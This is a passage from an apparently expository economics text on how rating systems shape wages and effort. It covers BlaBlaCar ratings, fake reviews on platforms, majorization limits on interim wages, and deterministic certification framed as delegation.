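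### Three rating systems on BlaBlaCar

BlaBlaCar, a ride-sharing platform where passengers share long trips with private drivers who set their own prices, changed its public ratings twice. These changes give some evidence on what happens when the answers have consequences. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) compared three periods on the platform.

Until February 2014, passengers only reported whether they would travel with the driver again. The platform then introduced five grades, with "Extraordinary" and "Excellent" at the top. In 2016 it renamed these two "Perfect" and "Very good". Average ratings jumped with each change, while a language model's scores for the tone of the written reviews rose only slightly and smoothly. The jumps therefore came mostly from the changes to the rating system rather than from better rides.

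Lambin and Palikot measured how informative each system was by calculating how much of the variation in the tone of a driver's next ten reviews a single rating explained. They did this for every rating after a driver's twentieth.

| Rating system | Ratings studied | Share of later quality explained by one rating | Expected later tone after the worst rating | After the best rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
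| Travel again, yes or no | 7,603 | 0.5% | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Five grades, "Extraordinary" at the top | 221,599 | 2.1% | 4.27 | 4.49 |
| Five grades, "Perfect" at the top | 1,960,368 | 3.7% | 4.23 | 4.49 |

The binary system explained almost nothing, and the last system explained seven times as much. All three figures are low partly because a single ride is a small sample and the tone of a review is an imperfect measure of quality. A driver's average over many rides would explain more. The comparison between systems is also less reliable than a randomized trial, because the drivers and passengers differed between periods, as did the available grades.

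Under the second system, 93% of ratings were in the top two grades, which passengers may have struggled to tell apart. Renaming them made the top grade easier to give, so average ratings rose, but a single rating became more informative. A higher average does not always mean a less useful scale. On the freelance platform, a more demanding top answer helped because too many workers had received the old one. In both cases, the scale's usefulness depends on whether customers divide the workers they usually meet into groups of different quality.

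Drivers' revenue on BlaBlaCar depends on their reviews. Drivers whom Lambin and Palikot classified as belonging to an ethnic minority earned 11.6% less than similar non-minority drivers when they had at most five reviews, and 3.3% less once they had more than fifteen. According to the estimated model, passengers expected a ride with a new minority driver to be worth 3.06 out of 5, but they rated such drivers 4.92 after the ride.

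During a railway strike in 2018, drivers filled more seats and so received reviews faster. After the strike, new drivers who had happened to drive on strike days earned an extra €2.86 per trip if they were minority drivers and €1.78 if they were not. In simulations with more precise reviews, new minority drivers made 79% more effort, and the gap in expected lifetime profits between minority and other drivers fell from €32.70 to €26.00. Correcting passengers' initial beliefs would have reduced the gap to €16.90.

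Reviews can fully reveal worker quality only if reviewers are fair. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, model customers who sometimes report good service from a marginalised group as bad. In their model, a platform that promotes highly rated providers serves customers better but reduces demand for that group.

Drivers may also get good reviews by charging low prices. New drivers on BlaBlaCar charge over 8% less than they do later, and 76% of their first reviews have five stars, compared with about 60% of reviews for established drivers. Some of this difference may come from the extra effort that Holmström's career concerns model predicts. But a low price can also lead passengers to rate a ride above its quality. *Harvesting Ratings* suggests that platforms should discourage excessive discounts by new sellers and account for the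 price paid when displaying ratings.

### When workers differ in their skill at gaming

Discounts and extra effort benefit the customer, but workers can also raise a score without doing better work, by pestering customers for stars or buying fake reviews. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider people who differ in their *natural action*, which here is the score they would get if nothing depended on it, and in their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can push the score above that.

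A numerical example shows the mechanism. Suppose a worker's natural score equals his quality q, and raising it by x costs him x²/(2g), where g is his gaming ability. Quality and gaming ability are unrelated, and both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Let g average 5, so that it is almost never negative. The worker's reward is S times the quality that employers expect of him, where S measures the stakes. If each extra point of score raises that expectation by b, he pushes his score up until the marginal cost, x/g, equals Sb. His score is then

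q + gSb.

The part of the score that comes from quality has a variance of 1, and the part that comes from gaming has a variance of S²b². Employers who apply Bayes' rule therefore credit quality with only a fraction of each point:

b = 1/(1 + S²b²).

When the stakes, S, are close to 0, b is 1 and the score reveals quality exactly. b falls to 0.5 at stakes of 2, 0.34 at 4 and 0.2 at 10. In this example b is also the share of the variance in quality that the score explains. The rest of the variation in scores reflects gaming ability, so at stakes of 10 a high score is much better evidence of gaming ability than of quality.

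If all workers were equally good at gaming, employers could subtract the extra points, as they subtract expected effort in Holmström's market. They lose information only because they cannot tell whose score has risen the most. Frankel and Kartik point out that if a score employers use also becomes visible to landlords or lenders, the stakes rise and employers learn less from it. In the example, a second audience that doubles the stakes from 2 to 4 cuts the share of quality that employers can explain from 50% to 34%. Rating rules designed to counter gaming are meant to limit this loss.

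### A large reward for a perfect score

Platforms often reward sellers for reaching a particular rating, for example with a badge or a better place in search results. Nguyen (2026), in *Suspicious Perfection*, studies what happens when sellers can pay to reach that rating. In the main example, half the sellers are good and half are bad, and the site shows ratings from 4.4 to 5.0. Good sellers tend to have higher honest ratings. Of the sellers with an honest 4.9, 81% are good, compared with 83% of those with an honest 5.0.

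Sellers raise their rating by buying five-star reviews. The site displays 5.0 once the exact average reaches 4.95. A seller whose real reviews average 4.9 needs one fake review for every real one to get there, while a seller whose real reviews average 4.4 needs eleven. Some sellers pay less for fake reviews than others, but all pay something. A higher rating may improve customers' opinion of the seller, and the site may also pay a fixed reward for the rating itself. The gain from customers' opinion is at most 1, which a seller gets when customers go from being certain he is bad to being certain he is good. Customers know all this and apply Bayes' rule.

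| Reward for showing 5.0 | Sellers showing 5.0 | Good sellers among those showing 4.9 | Good sellers among those showing 5.0 | Variance in quality that ratings explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can buy reviews | 12% | 81% | 83% | 36% |
| 0 | 16% | 68% | 79% | 23% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 65% | 19% |
| 16 | 93% | 81% | 53% | 4% |
| 40 | 99.5% | 81% | 50% | 0.3% |

Without a reward for reaching 5.0, some sellers buy their way to 4.9 and others to 5.0, and customers discount both ratings. With a large reward, any seller willing to pay for a better rating goes all the way to 5.0, so the only sellers left at 4.9 earned it honestly. Almost all sellers, good and bad, are then at 5.0. Customers are right to prefer a seller rated 4.9 to one rated 5.0, but they rarely find one. In this example, that preference starts at a reward of about 0.65, and at a reward of 16 the ratings explain only 4% of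 the differences in quality.

Customers cannot undo the damage by being sceptical, because they can work out that 53% of the sellers with 5.0 are good but not which ones. Nguyen proves that once the reward exceeds a certain size, raising it further always makes the ratings less informative in Blackwell's sense. Suppose 70% of honest 4.9 sellers keep that rating under one reward and 40% under a larger one. Anyone could turn the first set of ratings into the second by picking three in seven of the 4.9s at random and relabelling them 5.0. This relabelling cannot help any customer, whatever decision he has to make. When several equilibria exist, the proof compares corresponding ones, but the example has only one at rewards above about 15.

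The reversal requires the extra reward. If sellers gained only from what customers believed, no seller would pay more for a 5.0 that customers trusted less than a 4.9. All 5.0s would then be honest, so customers would trust them more. The reward does not have to be at the very top. With a badge worth 2 at a rating of 4.8, 42% of sellers show exactly 4.8, and only a third of them are good. Just over half of those with 4.7 are good, but almost no sellers show that rating. Airbnb's Superhost status requires an overall rating of at least 4.8, among other things, but this does not show that the same reversal happens there.

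Nguyen also finds a rule that avoids reversals, in which the platform divides a fixed amount of extra exposure among sellers according to the probability that a seller with their rating is good. But the platform needs to estimate quality from a source other than the manipulated stars, such as an audit or complaint records.

### How much depends on equal gaming costs

All of this assumes that sellers with the same honest rating face the same gaming costs, whatever their quality. Good and bad sellers with an honest 4.9 then buy reviews at the same rate, so the mix of good and bad among those who remain at 4.9 does not change. Good sellers may still cheat less overall, because they tend to start closer to the top.

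Nguyen acknowledges that the proofs need this assumption. Its importance is clear if, in the example, good and bad sellers move to 5.0 at different rates, regardless of their honest rating below 5.0.

| Good sellers who move to 5.0 | Bad sellers who move to 5.0 | Good sellers among those showing 4.9 | Good sellers among those showing 5.0 | Variance in quality that ratings explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
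| 85% | 85% | 81% | 51% | 5% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 48% | 5% |
| 95% | 80% | 52% | 54% | 7% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 17% | 67% |

Moderate differences barely change the loss of information, because most sellers still end up with the same rating. The reversal disappears more easily. If good sellers find it easier to collect extra reviews, perhaps because they have more satisfied customers to ask, most of the sellers left behind are worse than their honest rating suggests. In the third row, a 5.0 is again a slightly better sign than a 4.9.

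The last row reverses the main conclusion. If all bad sellers cheat and no good ones do, everyone below 5.0 must be good. Ratings then explain more of the differences in quality than they would if nobody could buy reviews. This lasts only as long as good sellers refuse to cheat, however large the reward. If a large enough reward could tempt every seller, almost everyone would eventually show 5.0 and the ratings would again reveal nothing.

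It is not known which row is closest to real markets. Nguyen cites a 2022 study by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio of bought reviews on Amazon, which found that mostly low-quality products used them. The study does not settle whether the assumption holds, because such products probably already had lower honest ratings. Other research has found that shoppers are sometimes most likely to buy products rated slightly below perfect, but prices, placement and the number of reviews could also explain this. Customers on most sites see how many reviews a seller has and when they arrived, whereas those in the model see only the rounded score. A direct test would need a platform that changed its reward for a rating, and a measure of quality that did not depend on stars.

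## Which wages a rating can produce, 2011 to 2026

Customers' leniency and sellers' cheating make online ratings less informative. Even a rater who measures quality exactly and can report it however he likes cannot freely choose workers' average wages, because employers set them.

### Three workers

Suppose qualities 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. If ratings report quality exactly, workers of these qualities earn wages of 1, 2 and 3. The table shows four other sets of interim wages.

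| Interim wages for quality 1, 2 and 3 | Best-paid worker gets (limit 3) | Two best-paid get (limit 5) | All three get (exactly 6) | Rating that produces these wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | Reports "1" or "2 or 3" |
| 1, 2.25, 2.75 | 2.75 | 5 | 6 | Reports exactly half the time, and "1" or "2 or 3" otherwise |
| 1.5, 1.5, 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | Reports "1 or 2" or "3" |
| 0.5, 2, 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6 | None |

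In the second row, a worker of quality 2 earns 2 when the rater reports the exact quality and 2.5 when the rater reports "2 or 3", so the worker's average wage is 2.25. A worker of quality 3 earns 3 or 2.5 and averages 2.75.

No rating can produce the last row, because employers would have to pay the best worker 3.5 on average when no worker is worth more than 3. The limits in the column headings come from the *mean-preserving-spread* (MPS) constraint. Under this constraint, the best-paid share of workers, whatever its size, cannot receive more in total than an equal share of the best workers is worth, and all workers together receive exactly what they are worth. If better workers earn more, the best-paid workers are the best workers, so their total pay cannot exceed their own total quality.

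We can see why by picking any 20 workers from a large population and swapping each of them for a random worker with the same signal. Employers pay each worker the average quality of everyone with the same signal, so the 20 replacements are worth, on average, exactly what the original 20 earn. No group of 20 is worth more than the best 20 in the population, so the original 20 cannot earn more than the best 20 are worth.

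The constraint keeps wages between the lowest and the highest quality, and it also rules out some wages within that range. For example, if four workers have quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, no rating can produce wages of 1, 1.5, 3.5 and 4. These wages add up to the right total, 10, but the two best workers would earn 7.5 together, more than their combined quality of 7.

Within these limits, a rater can make pay rise faster than quality at some quality levels if it rises more slowly at others. In the third row of the table, going from quality 2 to quality 3 raises a worker's pay by 1.5, compared with 1 under exact reports, but going from quality 1 to quality 2 doesn't raise it at all. If pay rose faster than quality at every step, the best workers would earn more than they are worth.

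### The constraint in general

Let a share f₁ of workers have the lowest quality q₁, a share f₂ the next lowest q₂, and so on up to q_N, and let w₁ to w_N be their interim wages. If wages rise with quality, the constraint is

f_k w_k + … + f_N w_N ≤ f_k q_k + … + f_N q_N for every k,

with equality when k = 1. Each sum covers the workers from quality q_k upwards.

When quality can take any value in a range, it is easier to rank workers from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). Let q̃(r) be the quality of the worker at rank r, and w̃(r) his interim wage. The constraint becomes

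∫ₜ¹ w̃(r) dr ≤ ∫ₜ¹ q̃(r) dr for every t from 0 to 1,

with equality at t = 0. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, q̃(r) = r, and the best-paid fifth can receive at most ∫ r dr from 0.8 to 1, which is 0.18. That is an average of 0.9 each.

Mathematicians say in this case that quality *majorizes* the interim wage, a notion that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya introduced in 1929. Equivalently, E[φ(w)] ≤ E[φ(q)] for every convex function φ (one whose graph curves upwards). Economists call quality a mean-preserving spread of wages, since it has the same average and varies at least as much.

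Xiao writes that the wage schedule belongs to the set MPS(q), which can mislead readers into thinking that wages are more spread out than q. The label comes from work on distribution functions, which give the share of workers below each level. A distribution function is the inverse of the ranked schedule q̃, so inverting both schedules reverses the comparison.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's principle that employers' beliefs average out to the belief they started with implies that total pay equals total quality. In 2011 they also showed the converse, that for any spread of beliefs with that average, some signal produces it. Their result covers employers' beliefs across the whole workforce, but not what employers will believe, on average, about a worker of a given quality.

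In the seminar slides *Optimal Rating Design*, Saeedi and Shourideh (2020) answered that question for wages that rise with quality. They called the interim wage *signaled quality* and proved that the partial sums above are the only limit on it. In *Extreme Points and Majorization*, Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021) described all the rising schedules that meet such a constraint. Xiao later used their description to prove the result for workers who choose their quality.

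### Two rounds of averaging

Xiao's proof that every rating must meet the constraint follows quality through two steps. Employers first average the quality of all workers with the same signal s, which gives the wage ω(s) = E[q | s]. A worker of quality q then averages this wage over the signals he might get, which gives w = E[ω(s) | q]. By Jensen's inequality, averaging numbers before applying a convex function never gives a higher result than averaging afterwards. Applying it to both steps gives

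E[φ(w)] ≤ E[φ(ω)] ≤ E[φ(q)].

With the 80% test, the variance falls from 0.25 for quality to 0.09 for the wages after the signal, and then to about 0.03 for the interim wages.

The same chain shows when pay can match quality. If every worker's interim wage equals his quality, the signal must reveal quality exactly. To prove it, take φ(x) = x², so that

E[w²] ≤ E[ω²] ≤ E[q²].

If w = q for every worker, the first and last terms are equal, so the middle term equals them too. The difference between E[q²] and E[ω²] is the average variance of quality among workers who share a signal. This variance must therefore be zero, so all workers with the same signal have the same quality, and employers can infer it exactly. The proof still works if the wage differs from quality for a share of workers too small to affect the averages, and with any other strictly convex function in place of x².

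A rating can pass this test without being a precise score. If a rater gives blue or green certificates at random to workers of quality 2, and to no one else, employers can still infer quality from either colour. A pass/fail certificate also reveals quality if all who pass have one quality and all who fail have another. A rating fails the test only when workers of different quality share a signal.

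Errors in a rating therefore do not cancel out in wages, even when each worker's average score equals his quality. Suppose that a test gives each of the three workers, whose qualities are 1, 2 and 3, a score equal to his quality half the time, one point higher a quarter of the time and one point lower a quarter of the time. Employers know that some workers with a score of 3 have quality 2, so they pay 2.67 for that score. Only a score of 4 proves that a worker has quality 3. The three workers' interim wages are 1.42, 2 and 2.58.

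The chain also links a worker's pay to what employers know. Since ω(s) is the average quality of everyone with signal s, E[wq] = E[ωq] = E[ω²], so the covariance between interim wages and quality equals the variance of the wages that employers pay. Dividing both by the variance of quality gives

slope of interim wages against quality = share of the variance in quality that ratings explain.

The 80% test explains 36% of the variance in ability, and a worker one unit abler earns 0.36 more. The same pattern holds in Hörner and Lambert's model of track records, where a worker one unit abler than average earns 0.6 more when employers can explain 60% of the variance in ability.

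### Why the order of wages matters

A rating cannot lead employers to pay the three workers in reverse, with a wage of 3 for quality 1, 2 for quality 2 and 1 for quality 3. These wages have the same total and the same spread as the qualities, so the best-paid worker gets no more than 3 and the two best-paid together get no more than 5. But E[w²] also equals E[q²], so the signal would have to reveal quality exactly, and employers would then pay the workers 1, 2 and 3.

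A rating cannot produce milder reversals either. With wages of 2.1, 2 and 1.9, pay would fall slightly as quality rose, so the slope would be negative. But the slope is a share of variance, which cannot be negative. A rating can therefore flatten the overall relationship between pay and quality but cannot reverse it.

Wages may still fall as quality rises over part of the range. Saeedi and Shourideh give an example with three equally common qualities, 0, 1/3 and 1. If a rater groups the best and worst workers together, both earn 1/2, while the middle worker earns 1/3. Some schedules meet the constraint on spread, but no rating can produce them. Wages of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3 for the worst, middle and best workers are less spread out than the qualities and have the same average, but under any rating the best worker's expected wage is at least the average quality, 4/9.

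Saeedi and Shourideh prove that these complications disappear if wages never fall as quality rises. Every such wage schedule that meets the MPS constraint comes from some rating. The result resembles older theorems by Blackwell, Rothschild and Stiglitz, and Strassen, which show that any less spread-out version of quality with the same mean is the distribution of E[q | s] for some signal s. Those theorems cover only the first round of averaging, so they establish which wages a signal can lead employers to pay, but not which workers will get them.

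Saeedi and Shourideh justify their focus on wages that rise with ability on the grounds that people can usually hide good results more easily than they can fake them. A middling student who would earn more by being taken for the worst one could leave some questions blank, so no rating could keep the middling student's wage below the worst student's.

### When wages need not rise with quality

Doval and Smolin (2021), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, describe what a rating can achieve, without assuming any order. They also let a person's payoff depend in any way on his type and on others' beliefs about him, so a wage equal to expected quality is a special case.

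Kamenica and Gentzkow's principle holds only for the average over all workers. Among workers of a given type, beliefs move toward the truth on average. In the 80% test, employers' belief that a worker is good averages 0.5 across the workforce but 0.68 among good workers. Doval and Smolin therefore multiply the payoff after each signal by the ratio of employers' new belief in the type to their original one. Averaging these adjusted payoffs over the whole workforce gives the average payoff for that type.

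For good workers in the 80% test, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 after a high signal and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 after a low one. The adjusted wages are 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Half of all workers get each signal, so the average is 0.68, which is the good worker's interim wage. With this adjustment, Doval and Smolin can plot the payoffs of all types at once and find every combination that some rating produces. Each combination needs at most twice as many signals as there are types.

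When pay equals expected quality, their result can be explained with pairs of workers. Suppose one worker is drawn at random, and a second is drawn, with replacement, from everyone who has the same signal. The first worker's interim wage is the expected quality of the second, given his own quality. In the 80% test, both workers are good in 34% of draws, both are bad in 34%, only the first is good in 16%, and only the second is good in the remaining 16%. A good worker's counterpart is therefore good with probability 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

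Doval and Smolin prove that a set of interim wages is possible exactly when it comes from a table of this kind. The table must be a *completely positive* matrix, meaning a sum of simple tables, one for each signal. The wages 3, 2, 1 fail this condition because a worker of quality 1 would always need a counterpart of quality 3 to earn 3. But if workers of both qualities hold the same signal, some draws must pair two workers of quality 1.

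Outside wages, information can change the total payoff as well as how it is divided. In one of Doval and Smolin's examples, an online marketplace advises a seller who sets prices. Consumers value the product at 1, 2 or 3. In the high group, which makes up 40% of consumers, 60% value it at 3, 20% at 2 and 20% at 1. In the low group, 60% value it at 1, 20% at 2 and 20% at 3. Without information, the seller charges 2, and consumers gain an average of 0.6 in the high group and 0.2 in the low group.

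Suppose that the marketplace instead puts all low-group consumers and half of the high group into one segment, and the rest of the high group into another. In the first segment, the seller is willing to charge 1, so low-group consumers gain 0.6 on average. High-group consumers gain 1.4 in the first segment and nothing in the second, where the price is 3, so they gain 0.7 on average. Both groups are better off. A rater cannot make every group of workers better off in this way when their quality is fixed, because their total pay never changes.

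### Building a rating for given wages

Saeedi and Shourideh show how to build a rating that produces any rising schedule within the limits. Suppose a rater wants the three workers to earn 1.2, 2.1 and 2.7.

He first divides each step in wages by the corresponding step in quality. Wages rise by 0.9 and then by 0.6, while quality rises by 1 each time, so the smallest ratio is 0.6. He therefore reports quality exactly 60% of the time. This contributes 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 to the three interim wages. The remaining 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 must come from the other 40% of the time, when wages average 1.5, 2.25 and 2.25.

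Workers of quality 2 and 3 now need the same wage, so the rater can treat them as one group with an average quality of 2.5. The wage rises by 0.75 between the two remaining groups and average quality rises by 1.5, a ratio of 0.5. He therefore reports the group in half of the remaining cases and issues a blank certificate in the other half. Overall, he reports the exact quality 60% of the time, reports only the group ("1" or "2 or 3") 20% of the time, and issues a blank certificate 20% of the time. A worker of quality 3 earns an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.7, as intended.

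The method works for any number of qualities, because each round merges at least two neighbouring groups. It uses the MPS constraint only to ensure that the smallest ratio, which is used as a probability, is at most 1. If the ratio were greater than 1, wages would rise faster than quality at every step and the best workers would earn more than they are worth, which the constraint rules out.

Kleiner and colleagues' theorem explains why such mixtures are enough. They call a schedule an *extreme point* if it is not an average of two other permitted schedules. They prove that every extreme point follows a simple pattern. It equals quality except on certain separate intervals, and within each interval everyone gets the interval's average. With three qualities there are four of these simple pooling rules:

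- reveal everything, which pays 1, 2 and 3
- pool the bottom two, which pays 1.5, 1.5 and 3
- pool the top two, which pays 1, 2.5 and 2.5
- pool everyone, which pays 2, 2 and 2.

Every permitted rising schedule is a weighted average of these four. With ten qualities there are 512 such rules, because a rater can either separate or merge each of the nine pairs of neighbouring qualities.

Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2026), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, a survey with the same title as their earlier article, give a simpler proof based on running totals. Adding up the qualities from the worst worker to the best gives 0, 1, 3 and 6. On a graph, these points form a curve that gets steeper, since each worker adds more than the one before. The curve for wages must start and end at the same points, never get flatter, and never fall below the quality curve. Wages of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 give 0,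 1.5, 3 and 6, which is allowed. Wages of 0.5, 2 and 3.5 give 0, 0.5, 2.5 and 6, which is not allowed because it falls below the quality curve.

If the wage curve bends at a point above the quality curve, that bend can be made slightly sharper or slightly gentler, so the curve is an average of two others and not an extreme point. An extreme point therefore either follows the quality curve or runs straight between two points on it, and workers along a straight stretch earn equal wages.

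Xiao's proof uses these rules. For each worker, the rater draws a pooling rule at random and reports the wage that the worker would get under it. Employers do not need to know which rule the rater drew. For example, a worker with a report of 2 might have quality 2 under exact reporting, or any quality under the rule that pools everyone. Workers with that report have an average quality of 2 under either rule, so employers pay 2.

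Different ratings can produce the same interim wages. Under the 80% test, good workers earn 0.68 on average and bad workers earn 0.32. The averages are the same under a rating that reports a worker's exact quality 36% of the time and otherwise issues a blank certificate. A third rating gives every bad worker a low signal and gives good workers a low signal 47% of the time. Employers then pay 1 for a high signal and 0.32 for a low one, so good workers again earn 0.68 on average. Each rating explains 36% of the variance in quality, and a worker who cares only about his average pay is indifferent between the three. But an employer who must avoid bad workers may prefer the third, because its high signal proves that a worker is good.

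### The same limit in auctions

Kleiner and colleagues show that auctions and contests have the same mathematical structure. Suppose two bidders compete for one object, and each bidder's rank by willingness to pay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the higher bidder always wins, a bidder of rank t wins with probability t, so bidders in the top half win 75% of the time on average.

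No auction can do better for bidders in the top half, because there is only one object to win and at least one bidder is in the top half three-quarters of the time. In general, a rising schedule of winning chances is possible if and only if, for every rank, the bidders above it have a combined chance of winning no greater than if the highest bidder always won. Economists call this Border's theorem, after a 1991 article by Kim Border.

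The quality of the best workers in a rating corresponds to the scarce object in an auction. Xiao points out that the two results are useful for the same reason. An auction designer can choose each bidder's chance of winning without specifying who wins in every possible case. Similarly, a rater can choose a quality and an interim wage for each ability without specifying the signals, and then check that the wages meet the constraint.

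### Why wages rise with ability

When workers choose their quality, Spence's single-crossing argument rules out interim wages that fall with ability. If a less able worker finds a higher wage worth the effort of producing higher quality, a more able worker does too.

The algebra is short. Multiply the worker's payoff by θ, which does not affect his choice, and write

U(θ) = θw(θ) − c(q(θ)),

where w(θ) and q(θ) are the interim wage and quality of a worker of ability θ. If a worker of ability θ′ copied him, he would get θ′w(θ) − c(q(θ)), which equals U(θ) + (θ′ − θ)w(θ). Nobody gains by copying, so U(θ′) must be at least that much. Exchanging the two workers gives a second inequality, and together they give

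(θ′ − θ)w(θ) ≤ U(θ′) − U(θ) ≤ (θ′ − θ)w(θ′).

If θ′ is greater than θ, the wage at θ′ must therefore be at least as high as at θ. This is the *monotonicity constraint*. As θ′ approaches θ, the inequalities also show that U rises at the rate w(θ). Adding up from the lowest ability, θ₀, gives the *envelope formula*:

U(θ) = U(θ₀) + ∫ w(x) dx, with x running from θ₀ to θ.

The wage schedule and the least able worker's payoff therefore determine every other worker's payoff, as well as each worker's quality, since c(q(θ)) = θw(θ) − U(θ). Xiao proves that the workers' choices are consistent with a schedule if and only if wages never fall with ability, the envelope formula holds and the least able worker is willing to take part. Some rating then produces the schedule if the wages also meet the MPS constraint. Letting workers choose from a menu of tests would not add any possibilities.

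These conditions limit how strongly a rater can motivate workers to produce quality. Where wages and quality change smoothly, the formula implies that one more unit of quality raises the interim wage by c′(q)/θ, the worker's cost of producing that unit. With c(q) = q²/2, the increase is q/θ. Under exact reports the increase is 1, so each worker chooses quality θ.

Suppose abilities are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and a rater wants every worker to choose a quality 50% above their ability. Qualities would then run from 1.5 to 3, and wages would have to rise 1.5 times as fast as quality. For total pay to equal total quality, the most able worker would have to earn 3.375. No employer would pay that, because no worker's quality is above 3.

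A rater could make average wages rise half as fast as quality, from 0.625 for the least able worker to 0.875 for the most able. It would report a worker's exact quality half the time and issue a blank certificate otherwise.

An example in Saeedi and Shourideh's slides has two equally common abilities, 1 and 2, and the same cost function. Under exact reports, the workers choose qualities 1 and 2 and keep 0.5 and 1 after costs. If the rater instead reports the exact quality with probability 2/3 and issues a blank certificate otherwise, the less able worker chooses quality 2/3 and the abler one still chooses 2, so employers pay the average, 4/3, for a blank certificate. The interim wages are then 8/9 and 16/9, which add up to the same total as the qualities but are closer together.

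The less able worker now keeps 0.67 and the abler one 0.78. If the abler worker copied the other and chose 2/3, he would also keep 0.78, so he has no reason to switch. The rating must penalize any quality other than 2/3 or 2 enough that nobody chooses it. This rating is the best one for the less able worker.

In this example, the rater can bring the wages of two workers of different quality closer together but cannot make them equal. Xiao notes that when workers choose their quality, a schedule that pools different qualities cannot last. If a rater reported "2 or 3" for both of the better workers in the first example, each would earn 2.5. The worker of quality 3 could then save effort by dropping to quality 2, and employers would soon pay 2 for the same report. A simple pooling rule is consistent with workers' choices only if everyone in a pool has the same quality, so each worker's wage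 equals his quality.

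## Ratings without chance when workers choose their quality, 2020 onwards

When workers choose their quality, a rating cannot keep pooling different qualities. Xiao shows that if a rating is deterministic, each worker's wage equals his own quality, whether the rating has two grades or a hundred.

Suppose a school gives an A for quality of at least 0.8, a B from 0.5 up to 0.8, a C from 0.3 up to 0.5, and a fail below that. Employers see only the letter, so all students with a B earn the same. A student who aims for a B therefore stops at 0.5, since reaching 0.7 would take more effort for the same pay. Employers know this and pay 0.5 for a B. If they paid 0.65, the middle of the range, every B student would still stop at 0.5 and employers would lose 0.15 on each. By the same argument, employers pay 0.8 for an A, 0.3 for a C and 0 for a fail.

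For the general proof, let q_s be the lowest quality that leads to signal s. Any higher quality with the same signal costs more and brings the same wage, so nobody chooses it. Everyone with signal s then has quality q_s, and Bayes' rule gives E[q | s] = q_s. The result holds for any number of signals, any distribution of ability and any cost function that increases with quality. Each signal needs a lowest quality, so a pass mark has to be "at least 0.5" and not "above 0.5".

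Each worker's pay then equals their quality, so the MPS constraint holds automatically. Employers learn every worker's quality but may learn very little about ability.

### What the proof leans on

Xiao notes that the result fails if workers cannot control their quality exactly, so that the same investment can lead to different qualities. A student who is unsure how well he will do may aim above the pass mark to be safe, and students of different quality then get the same pass.

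The theory also requires workers to care only about their wage and the cost of earning it. Evidence from Wellesley College suggests that students have other motives. In the fall of 2014 the college began requiring pass/fail grades for first-semester students, while instructors still recorded letter grades privately. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, in *Making the Letter Grade*, compared students just before and after the change and found that the recorded grades fell by 0.13 grade points, or 23% of a standard deviation. After considering other causes, such as students moving into science courses with lower grades, they conclude that the drop is consistent with less effort. The direction fits the theory, but students who cared only about passing would have fallen to the pass mark.

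Finally, employers have to pay for quality. If they pay for ability instead, as in Spence's market, workers with the same coarse signal earn the average ability of their group. Suppose abilities are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, effort e costs e²/(2θ) for a worker of ability θ, effort adds nothing to a worker's value, and a test passes anyone whose effort reaches 0.67. If everyone with ability of at least t passes, employers pay (1 + t)/2 for a pass and (0.1 + t)/2 for a fail. The difference is 0.45 for any t, which equals the cost of passing for a worker of ability 0.5. Workers above 0.5 therefore pass and earn 0.75, and the rest earn 0.3.

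Everyone who passes still chooses quality exactly at the pass mark, but this no longer makes the group uniform, because its members' abilities are fixed and range from 0.5 to 1. Employers therefore overpay the weakest by 0.25 and underpay the best by the same amount.

### Three ratings with the same mean wage, or nearly

Now suppose employers pay for quality again. Abilities are still spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, and c(q) = q²/2. Under exact reports, each worker again chooses q = θ, so mean quality is 0.55.

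Suppose the rater instead reports quality exactly from 0.2 upwards and reports nothing below that. This is called lower censorship, and some schools practise it by releasing precise scores only above a failing grade. A worker of ability 0.1 would have to spend 0.2²/(2 × 0.1) = 0.2 to reach the standard, which equals what he would earn, so he is just willing to do it. Workers between 0.1 and 0.2 all produce 0.2, and those above 0.2 produce quality equal to their ability θ, as before. Mean quality rises to about 0.556.

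A pass/fail test with the pass mark at 1 gives the same mean quality, about 0.556. Passing costs 1/(2θ), so only workers with ability of at least 0.5 pass. These five workers in nine all produce quality 1, and the rest produce 0.

| | Exact reports | Lower censorship at 0.2 | Pass/fail at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality, and mean wage | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Mean cost of effort | 0.275 | 0.282 | 0.385 |
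| Mean net pay | 0.275 | 0.273 | 0.170 |
| Workers who produce nothing | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| What employers learn about ability | Every worker's ability | Exact ability above 0.2, one group below | Whether it reaches 0.5 |
| Variance in ability explained | 100% | 99.9% | 74% |

Every worker's wage equals his quality in all three columns, but an employer who also wants to know a worker's ability learns much less from the pass/fail test.

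Workers as a group do worst under the pass/fail test, because able workers work harder to reach a higher quality than they would otherwise choose. No deterministic rating leaves any worker better off than exact reports do, because a worker is always paid the value of his own quality and a rating can only remove some of the qualities he might have chosen.

### Zapechelnyuk's reduction to delegation

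Zapechelnyuk (2020) uses that last observation in *Optimal quality certification* to turn the design of a certificate into a much simpler problem. Under the school's letter grades, a student effectively picks a quality of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 and earns that amount. The grading rule affects him only through this menu.

The menu has to contain 0 because a worker can always decline to be rated. Any menu that contains 0 can be turned back into a rating. The rater gives each quality on the menu its own signal, and gives any quality between two menu items the same signal as the lower one. So the rater can ignore signals and employers' beliefs and just decide which qualities to allow.

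Economists had studied such menus since a 1984 article by Holmström on *delegation*. In a delegation problem, a principal lets a better-informed agent choose an action from a permitted set. A company might let a regional manager, who knows the local market, choose the size of a new shop from an approved list. A list with a single size is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which corresponds to a pass/fail test. Allowing every size above a minimum is called threshold delegation, which corresponds to lower censorship.

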